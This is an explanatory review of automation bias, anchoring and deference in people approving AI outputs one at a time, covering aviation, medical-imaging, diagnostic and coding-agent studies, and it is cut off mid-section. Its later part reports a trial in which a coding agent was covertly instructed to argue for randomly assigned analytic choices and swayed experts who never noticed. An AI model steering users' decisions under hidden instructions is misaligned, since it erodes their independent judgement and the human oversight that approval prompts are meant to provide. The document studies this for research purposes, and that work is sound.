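# Automation bias and anchoring when people approve AI outputs one at a time

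## What a person does when approving an AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. It now matters to anyone who approves AI outputs, such as a radiologist reading a scan that software has already scored or a programmer whose coding agent proposes a command. Much of this work is per-item approval, in which a person accepts or rejects each output separately. The person is there as a safeguard, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warned that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself improve outcomes. The result depends largely on what the person does in the seconds before accepting an output.

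### One approval, step by step

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Under manual review, the default on most plans until August 2026, it waits for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Suppose a programmer has asked it to free up disk space, and it proposes deleting a folder called "build-old". The programmer presses one key to allow the command or another to refuse it.

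The request shows her an answer before she has worked out her own. Anchoring is the tendency for a final judgement to stay close to a value or answer seen first. Here it probably means that she asks whether anything is wrong with deleting this folder, rather than which folders are safe to delete. The request also directs her attention. If a runaway log file keeps filling the disk and the agent has not noticed it, she will get no prompt about it, so she may overlook it too. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error.

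She then decides how closely to check the request, often without noticing that she is deciding. The agent's last forty requests were fine, so she may check this one less carefully. Complacency means reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right. Some of it is sensible, since nobody can inspect everything, but it becomes a fault when checking drops further than the system's reliability and the stakes justify. Deleting a folder is much harder to undo than listing its contents, yet both requests can appear in the same box and take the same keystroke to approve. Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for the drift in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

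If she does check, she needs evidence from somewhere other than the agent. She can open the folder or search the project for scripts that use it. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because any mistake behind the proposal may have shaped the explanation too. The time this takes matters. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review's conclusion that the harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly.

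Suppose a programmer finds that a release script still reads from "build-old". She now has to weigh that against the agent's proposal, and people can get this wrong even with the evidence in front of them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which users follow the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The weak form looks much like complacency and, according to the article, plausibly amounts to negligence. The two forms probably need different remedies. Making evidence easier to find should help someone who never looked, but it does little for a programmer who saw the release script and decided that the agent must know better.

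She then accepts, edits or rejects the output. If she accepts the deletion when the release script needs the folder, she makes a commission error, which means accepting or acting on a wrong output. If nobody has run the script for years and she rejects the deletion because of the script, she blocks a good proposal. Editing the command in that case would be overcorrection, which means changing an output that was right.

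Researchers call it *over-reliance* when a reviewer, across many outputs, tends to follow the system where it is wrong, and *under-reliance* when the reviewer tends to ignore it where it is right. Romeo and Conti treat both as trust that does not match what the system can do. An accepted error is not always a sign of bias. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone, and who has no further evidence to consult, does better by following a system that is right 94% of the time, and will accept some wrong outputs as a result. To show bias, an experimenter has to show that the reviewer had better grounds for a decision than the system's output.

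### The cockpit experiments

The early aviation studies met that condition. Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, spent much of the 1990s studying how people use automated flight aids. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of pilots accustomed to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios designed to allow both omission and commission errors. The researchers used "automation bias" to mean the errors of both kinds that people make when they treat an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement" for gathering information and thinking it through.

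The clearest numbers come from a simpler experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this programme. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted six times. The students who had the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they had no good reason to follow it when a gauge contradicted it.

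Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They generally deferred to the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds, though this is a correlation from a questionnaire they filled in afterwards.

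The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. By Skitka's averages, on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the aided students got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85, a gain of about 11. On the 12 it got wrong, the aided students got fewer than six right and the unaided students nearly all, a loss of about 6. The aid helped overall because it failed on only 12 events in 100. If people behaved the same with a worse aid, the benefit would disappear at roughly one failure in five, although a worse aid would presumably make them more careful. Counting correct responses also gives every event equal weight. Where one missed event can do more harm than a hundred prompt responses do good, the same behaviour could do more harm than good even with a far more reliable aid.

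Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to each directive made a measurable difference to either type of error. Students trained that they *must* verify every directive followed 3.31 of the six wrong ones on average, against 3.84 for those told only that they could, which was not a significant improvement. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand reduced the average to 2.59. It had no effect on omissions, perhaps because the reviewer has no directive to be suspicious of when the system misses something.

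Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency mainly where people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Experts showed it as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also appeared in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both, whereas earlier work had mostly treated them as separate problems.

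They also state flatly in their abstract that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result only if "prevent" means "eliminate entirely". Her best-trained group made about a third fewer commission errors than the group with ordinary training, but still followed more than two in every six wrong directives.

### The evidence with AI systems

The older findings seem mostly to hold for current AI systems, even though a cockpit aid of the 1990s announced that a gauge was in the red and current systems write diagnoses and computer code, often with a fluent explanation. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants, and healthcare was the most common setting. They found that professional experience was the most important protection against automation bias, though experienced clinicians also followed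 wrong advice. The AI's explanations often raised people's trust in it without making their decisions more accurate.

That review has two limitations. It included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, which may favour studies that found it, and it excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their research on the subject. Even so, three of the included studies did not find the bias. In one, on decisions about teachers' employment, participants followed the algorithm selectively, mostly when its advice matched a stereotype they already held. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, seems to describe this better than deference to machines.

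Automation bias is also hard to measure. The most common measure in the 35 studies was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations, which on its own cannot distinguish people the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. A stricter method records each person's own answer first and counts only the correct answers they abandoned after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this method with pathology experts and found a rate of about 7%, even though the AI improved performance overall.

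The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, both in medical diagnosis and in everyday uses such as writing. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The report finds little research on long-term effects. It describes the idea that many small losses of individual judgement could add up to affect whole institutions as "highly speculative", with no good method yet for measuring it. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence about a single session than about how a reviewer changes over a year.

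### What an approval rate leaves out

Outside the laboratory, an organisation usually has a log of which outputs its reviewers accepted. The easiest measure to calculate from it is the approval rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts. The organisation can't safely conclude from a high rate that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, or from a few rejections that the reviewer is vigilant.

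Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are dangerous, and two reviewers each reject 30. The first rejects all 10 dangerous outputs and 20 harmless ones, while the second rejects 1 dangerous output and 29 harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but their catch rates (the share of wrong or dangerous outputs a reviewer rejects) are 100% and 10%. The second reviewer approves nine dangerous outputs, yet 961 of that reviewer's 970 approvals, or 99%, are of harmless outputs. Rejecting 30 outputs at random would catch at least one dangerous output about 26% of the time, so the second reviewer's one catch is weak evidence that they checked the outputs at all.

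The approval rate limits the share of dangerous outputs a reviewer can catch. A reviewer who approves 97% of 1,000 outputs rejects 30, so if 50 were dangerous, the reviewer caught at most 60% of them and could have caught none. The 97% in this example is realistic, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives the same approval rate for that product's permission prompts, most of which were probably for safe and routine commands.

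*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a framework for analysing how well an observer distinguishes signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bad outputs from good ones, from response bias, a general readiness to flag outputs as bad. The two reviewers in the example reject equally often but differ enormously in sensitivity. If a manager demanded more rejections, the second reviewer could easily comply without becoming more sensitive, rejecting more harmless outputs while still approving most of the dangerous ones.

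Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were dangerous, and the log does not contain that information. One solution is to plant known errors among the real items. Skitka's six false directives served this purpose. On the 88 events where her monitoring aid worked properly, a student who read the gauges and a student who simply obeyed the aid could have left identical records, so they could be distinguished only on the events where it failed.

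Whether a particular approval was sound is a separate question from whether the reviewer still exercises independent judgement over many approvals. An approval is sound if the reviewer looked at as much evidence as the stakes called for and that evidence supported accepting, regardless of how the decision turns out. A single approval can't show whether the reviewer's judgement is independent, because that depends on what she would have done with different outputs, such as whether she would have refused a harmful command or chosen differently if the agent had suggested something else.

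A programmer might approve her agent's preferred way of structuring the code two hundred times, with a decent reason each time, and find that the agent's preferences have settled most of the design even though she approved every part of it. This is accumulated deference. It can happen without anyone making a mistake, so checking whether each approval was sound would not detect it.

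## How a suggestion pulls the reviewer's answer towards it

For some tasks, such as estimating the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, researchers can establish the right answer independently. They can then measure how far an AI suggestion moves people's answers and whether it makes those answers more accurate. Experiments show fairly consistently that doctors do worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. It is much less clear how large this effect is in ordinary work, or whether it depends at all on the suggestion coming from a machine.

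### Why a suggestion moves an estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group whose number was 10 and 45% in a group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

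Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number in front of them and move away from it but stop too early. A starting value that people work out themselves has the same effect. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. Both groups probably had time for only the first few multiplications, which give a larger running total when the large numbers come first. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

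If this explanation is right, a pathologist who thinks an AI estimate of 60% tumour cells is too high will lower it only until it seems plausible. She may stop at 52% when she would have said 40% without the AI. If 60% looks plausible to her, she may not adjust it at all. The pull should be stronger when she is rushed, because she has less time to adjust.

A rival explanation is that people search selectively for evidence that fits the suggestion. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after 140. Neither number could be right, yet when people then guessed his age at death, the first group's average was 50 and the second's was 67. Considering an answer, even an absurd one, seems to bring to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then shape the estimate. A radiologist checking a suggested diagnosis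 of pneumonia may look hardest for the shadows that pneumonia would cause. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) offer this in *Do as AI say* as a possible reason why doctors in their experiment followed wrong advice about chest X-rays.

Selective search can also change the evidence available. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians saw an AI system's classification of each patient, decided whether to give a treatment and then learned the outcome. Wrong classifications influenced which patients they treated, and so which outcomes they saw. A physician who treats nearly everyone the AI selects has little chance to learn how those patients would have fared without treatment.

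The third explanation is that people treat the suggestion as information. An AI estimate usually contains a good deal of information about the image it came from, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune contains none about African countries. But some of the classic effect may still arise because participants take the wheel's number as a hint. A few later experimenters chose anchors in an openly random way, such as by rolling a die, and found no anchoring.

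Using a suggestion as information can be quite rational, and a simple model shows how far a reviewer should move. Suppose that her errors and the AI's are independent and average out to zero, with standard deviations *r* for the reviewer and *a* for the AI. The weighted average of their two answers with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI's answer this weight:

*r*² / (*r*² + *a*²)

If the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, the AI's answer should get a weight of 0.5. If the reviewer's errors are typically 10 percentage points and the AI's are 5, the weight is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8, and a reviewer who moved only halfway towards the AI's answer would be giving it too little weight. These weights assume that the two make independent errors. If a badly stained slide misleads both in the same direction, averaging their answers won't remove the shared error.

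A pull towards the AI's answer isn't always a mistake. All three explanations could be true of the same person, and they call for different remedies. More time should help someone who stops adjusting too early, but someone who uses it to look for confirming evidence may only become more confident. A reviewer who treats the AI's answer as information mainly needs to know where the AI tends to fail.

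### Weight of advice

Researchers often express the size of the pull as the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's initial answer and the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 52%, she has moved 12 of the 20 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she kept her own answer, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she goes past it.

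Rosbach and colleagues summarise earlier research on how far people move their answers towards advice. People typically move about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, although moving halfway would generally be rational when the advice is sound and independent. The average was about 45% in one set of experiments with algorithmic advice, and 54% among general practitioners who used an AI system to assess cancer risk. People may discount a machine's advice less than a person's, but these figures come from different tasks.

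Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. Reviewers who always move halfway towards the suggestion have an average of 0.5, and so do reviewers who adopt half of the suggestions outright and ignore the rest. The all-or-nothing reviewers would adopt some of the AI's worst errors in full. The formula also works poorly when the initial answer is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 59%, sees 60% and settles on 55% has a weight of −4, and someone who starts at 60% has no defined weight because the formula divides by zero. Researchers often cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1, but this can hide overreactions.

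The larger difficulty with per-item approval is that usually nobody records the reviewer's initial answer. Suppose a log shows that the AI proposed 60% and the reviewer entered 52%. The weight was 0.6 if she would have said 40% alone, zero if she would have said 52%, and −1 if she would have said 56%. If she approved the 60%, the log is the same whether she already agreed with it or gave up an estimate of 40%. Asking her afterwards is a poor substitute, because the suggestion may have changed her memory of what she would have said.

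Researchers can't measure how far a yes-or-no judgement or a diagnosis moves towards a suggestion, so they count changed answers instead. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can overstate the pull considerably, because some would have given the same wrong answer without it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had to answer before seeing any advice had already given the AI's answer on 25.58% of the items the AI got wrong.

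*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often physicians reach the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own, by running the AI in the background of some consultations without showing its suggestions. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Most of the apparent deference was therefore probably coincidence, with the same symptoms misleading both the physician and the AI. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but with so few consultations the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

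### Tumour cells under a countdown

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues did include a first answer from every participant. They recruited 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this estimate to help judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If it is too high, they may test a sample with too little tumour and miss a mutation that would have changed the treatment.

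Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same 20 images again, this time with an AI prediction beside each one. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The researchers used a working AI model and left its errors uncorrected, so the experts faced the kind of mistakes a real system makes. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

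The researchers measured automation bias and anchoring separately. They counted a case as automation bias when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. For anchoring, they measured how far the second estimate depended on the AI's, whether or not the expert's answer crossed 25%. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the expert's first estimate is 22% and the AI's estimate is 40%. A second estimate of 24% shows a slight pull towards the AI's answer but leads to the same decision about the test. A second estimate of 31% is halfway to the AI's answer and also counts as automation bias because it is above 25%.

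Experts gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (the 7% given earlier). This error could only happen on images the AI got wrong, so the rate on those images was higher. In another 29 assessments, the AI's correct suggestion led an expert to fix a wrong answer. Experts who moved across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI were therefore wrong slightly more often than right. Yet the average error of their estimates fell by about two and a half percentage points when they had the AI. A tool can evidently improve estimates on average while doing little for the decisions that depend on them.

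To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each second estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. For a given first estimate, an AI prediction 10 points higher went with a second estimate 4.4 points higher. The experts seem to have given the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own first estimate.

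That is probably an overestimate, because the experiment had no group that estimated the images twice without the AI. People's estimates vary from one day to another. An expert who said 40% in the first round might have said 48% in the second without help, but if the AI's prediction was 60%, the analysis would attribute part of that change to the AI. More generally, an expert's second estimate and a reasonably good AI prediction both tend towards the truth, so they will be correlated even if the expert ignores the AI. Some of the 38 reversals could also be ordinary variation in estimates near 25%.

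The AI's prediction had a coefficient of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts apparently gave good advice more weight but could not ignore bad advice completely. The same problem affects this comparison, however, because sorting the images this way puts the experts' worst first estimates in the "good advice" group. A second unaided look would probably have improved those estimates anyway, which would make the experts look better at telling good advice from bad than they were.

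This objection applies less to the comparison between hurried and unhurried images, since both had the same two-week gap. With the countdown running, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Insufficient adjustment could explain this shift, but so could sensible use of information. The experts' unaided error rose from 13.55 points to 15.29 under time pressure, and people have reason to rely more on the AI when their own judgement becomes less reliable.

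Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, as there were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, estimates were off by an average of 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. With so few cases and standard deviations close to 20 points, this difference could easily be due to chance.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level measure of experience, or 0.18 between experts with under five years' experience and those with over fifteen. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. Experts who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers also relied on the AI more, but it isn't clear which caused the other.

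### Mammograms with false suggestions

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it in detail. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a category for every image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

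| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well, so an audit of those images would have shown little difference between beginners and veterans. When the suggestion was wrong, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those images wrong.

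The fall of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of it reflects the help that right suggestions gave. If those readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. That high error rate made the overall damage in the experiment much greater than a hospital should expect, but it doesn't directly inflate the last column of the table, which covers only images with wrong suggestions.

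In a 2026 eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses were omission errors. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a suggestion that there was nothing to find. The experiment can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because it had only ten readers and used deliberately difficult cases.

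Other experiments found a weaker pull. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly kept their own answers. They ended with the right answer in 85.6% of cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but in only 10.04% of cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

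The choice of participants and tasks probably explains some of this variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and the workers had little reason to check the AI's answers. All four studies that did not find the bias gave experts a task from their own field. The mammography experiment is a clear exception, since it gave specialists familiar work and found a very large effect.

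### Doctors trained to question the AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow AI's mistakes. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources, but did not have to use either.

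The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate mistakes in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the mistakes were subtle but meant to be detectable by trained doctors. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

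The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones. Only half of the altered group's cases contained a mistake, so if the two groups did equally well on the other cases, the adjusted score gap on the cases with mistakes was presumably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

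The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from automation bias. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge would help.

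### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken referral letter will also do worse than one who reads an accurate letter, and nobody would call that automation bias. Qazi and colleagues' plan in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?*, defines automation bias as the difference in score between the two groups. That definition assumes that the machine was responsible. The trial supports the narrower claim that trained physicians failed to filter out mistakes they were supposed to be able to detect.

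To test whether the AI label matters, the trial would need another group who received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attributed to an experienced colleague instead of ChatGPT. If this group scored as badly as the ChatGPT group, the label would have made no difference. A group with no recommendations would also help, because the existing comparison mixes the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Suppose physicians scored 80% without advice, 73% with wrong advice from ChatGPT and 78% with the same advice from a colleague. Bad advice would then lower scores by 2 points whoever it came from, and the AI label would lower them by another 5.

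Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups, and the supposed source made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases that came with inaccurate advice.

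The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it. So a reviewer's stated distrust of AI is weak evidence that she is checking its output.

These results favour the objection but don't settle it. The experiment had no group without advice, and the source could have had an effect too small to detect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the wider research on humans as unsettled, with some experiments finding that people punish a machine's errors more heavily than a person's and others finding that they rely on machines more. Wording the advice identically also removes a difference that may matter in practice. ChatGPT writes long, fluent explanations, while a busy colleague might offer a sentence and admit to being unsure. Testing whether this difference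 matters would require advice that real colleagues wrote in their own way.

The timing of the advice also differs. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas an automated system can show them its answer before they begin. The machine may therefore anchor doctors more often, even if they trust it no more than a colleague. In that case, teaching reviewers to distrust AI would not address the cause, which is seeing a confident answer from any source before forming their own.

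## Deference on judgement calls, and why reviewers do not notice it

Researchers can count it as a mistake when a pathologist moves a tumour-cell estimate to the wrong side of 25%, but many professional decisions have no right answer. For example, an analyst studying whether a programme made farms more productive can measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent, and a competent colleague could defend either. If an AI agent proposes one of these measures and the analyst approves it, she has made no error, but she may not have made the decision herself.

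Over-reliance and commission errors both require a wrong output, so neither can occur in a judgement call where both options are defensible, and a catch rate has nothing to measure. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) criticises research on over-reliance for assuming that each decision has a correct answer. It calls decisions without one "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence supports more than one choice and what people choose depends on their prior beliefs and assumptions.

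People bring such beliefs to their work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a project in which many teams of social scientists analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A later reanalysis found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. The beliefs affected the results through technical choices, such as which countries and survey years to include. An analyst who ignores her AI agent therefore still brings her own bias to the analysis.

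How often analysts agree with an agent is a poor measure of its influence, since many might have made the same choice alone. Recording first answers, as the pathology experiment did, only works if analysts form an answer before they see the agent's.

Randomising the agent's preference solves both problems. A coin flip decides which option each analyst's agent favours, so the analysts whose agents favour harvest per hectare should be much like those whose agents favour harvest per dollar. If the two groups then choose differently, the agent's preference caused the difference. The experimenter doesn't need to know which option was better, or what any particular analyst would have chosen alone. However, this method can't show whether the agent's influence did any harm.

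### A coin flip for each decision

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in a trial they published in October 2026. It tested a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, spent about an hour on an analysis with Claude Code. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), all of them had passed a test on the subject, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

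The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advice service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and set a threshold of a roughly 3% to 4% increase in productivity. It did not define productivity, so each analyst had to choose a definition and make three other decisions to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured.

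| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or productivity levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

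Each of these decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points, which is a lot against a threshold of 3% to 4%. Suppose that farms taking the advice harvested 6% more per hectare but also spent 5% more on fertiliser and labour. Their yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1%. Both calculations are correct, but the service would pass the board's test on yield per hectare and fail it on yield per unit of cost.

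The researchers put the result of each coin flip into the agent's hidden instructions. They told the agent to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the work reached that decision and make the strongest case the data allowed. They forbade it to lie, invent data or conceal unfavourable results, and let it change sides if the evidence clearly went against that option. No analyst knew about the coin flips, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, none guessed.

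Across the four decisions, analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. An agent with no influence would have matched their choices 50% of the time. The 86% therefore includes some lucky matches, and a little algebra removes them. Let *f* be the share of choices that follow the agent whichever way it leans. The remaining choices ignore the agent, and half of those will match the coin flip by luck:

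follow rate = *f* + (1 − *f*)/2

A follow rate of 0.86 gives an *f* of 0.72. The researchers got the same number by comparing the two groups directly. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose a given option if her agent favoured it than if her agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). So the coin apparently determined about seven decisions in ten. If a few analysts deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent proposed, the share who deferred to it was higher than 72%.

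### Analysts who already had a view

On 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion when the agent offered one. This fits the idea that seeing a confident answer early makes analysts defer, but the trial can't confirm it because the researchers did not randomise who gave a view first.

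In 38 cases, however, the analyst had already stated a preference. When the agent then argued for the other option, analysts switched 60% of the time. When it agreed with them, they switched 6% of the time, which is a rough baseline for how often people change their minds without opposition. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's opposition raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points. One analyst, according to 新智元, spent more than 40 minutes on the background material and wrote a detailed plan before giving the agent any work. The agent disagreed with two parts of the plan and explained why, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

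Most people who had their own view still deferred to the AI. Thirty-eight cases are too few to measure the effect precisely, but it would have to be several times smaller not to matter.

Expertise did not clearly protect them either. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced them. This seems to conflict with the mammography and pathology experiments, in which veterans resisted bad suggestions better than beginners did, and with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with the same agentic tool while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and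 examined the agent's work, so they finished less of the test.

The most likely explanation is that expertise helps people spot mistakes, and the agent in the farming trial was not making one. A veteran radiologist can see that a suggested category doesn't fit a mammogram, but a veteran analyst who examines a proposal to weight all farms equally will find it reasonable. Her experience gives her no reason to object unless she also asks whether the alternative was just as reasonable. It is also possible that 50 people were too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between veterans and beginners.

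### How the choices reached the board

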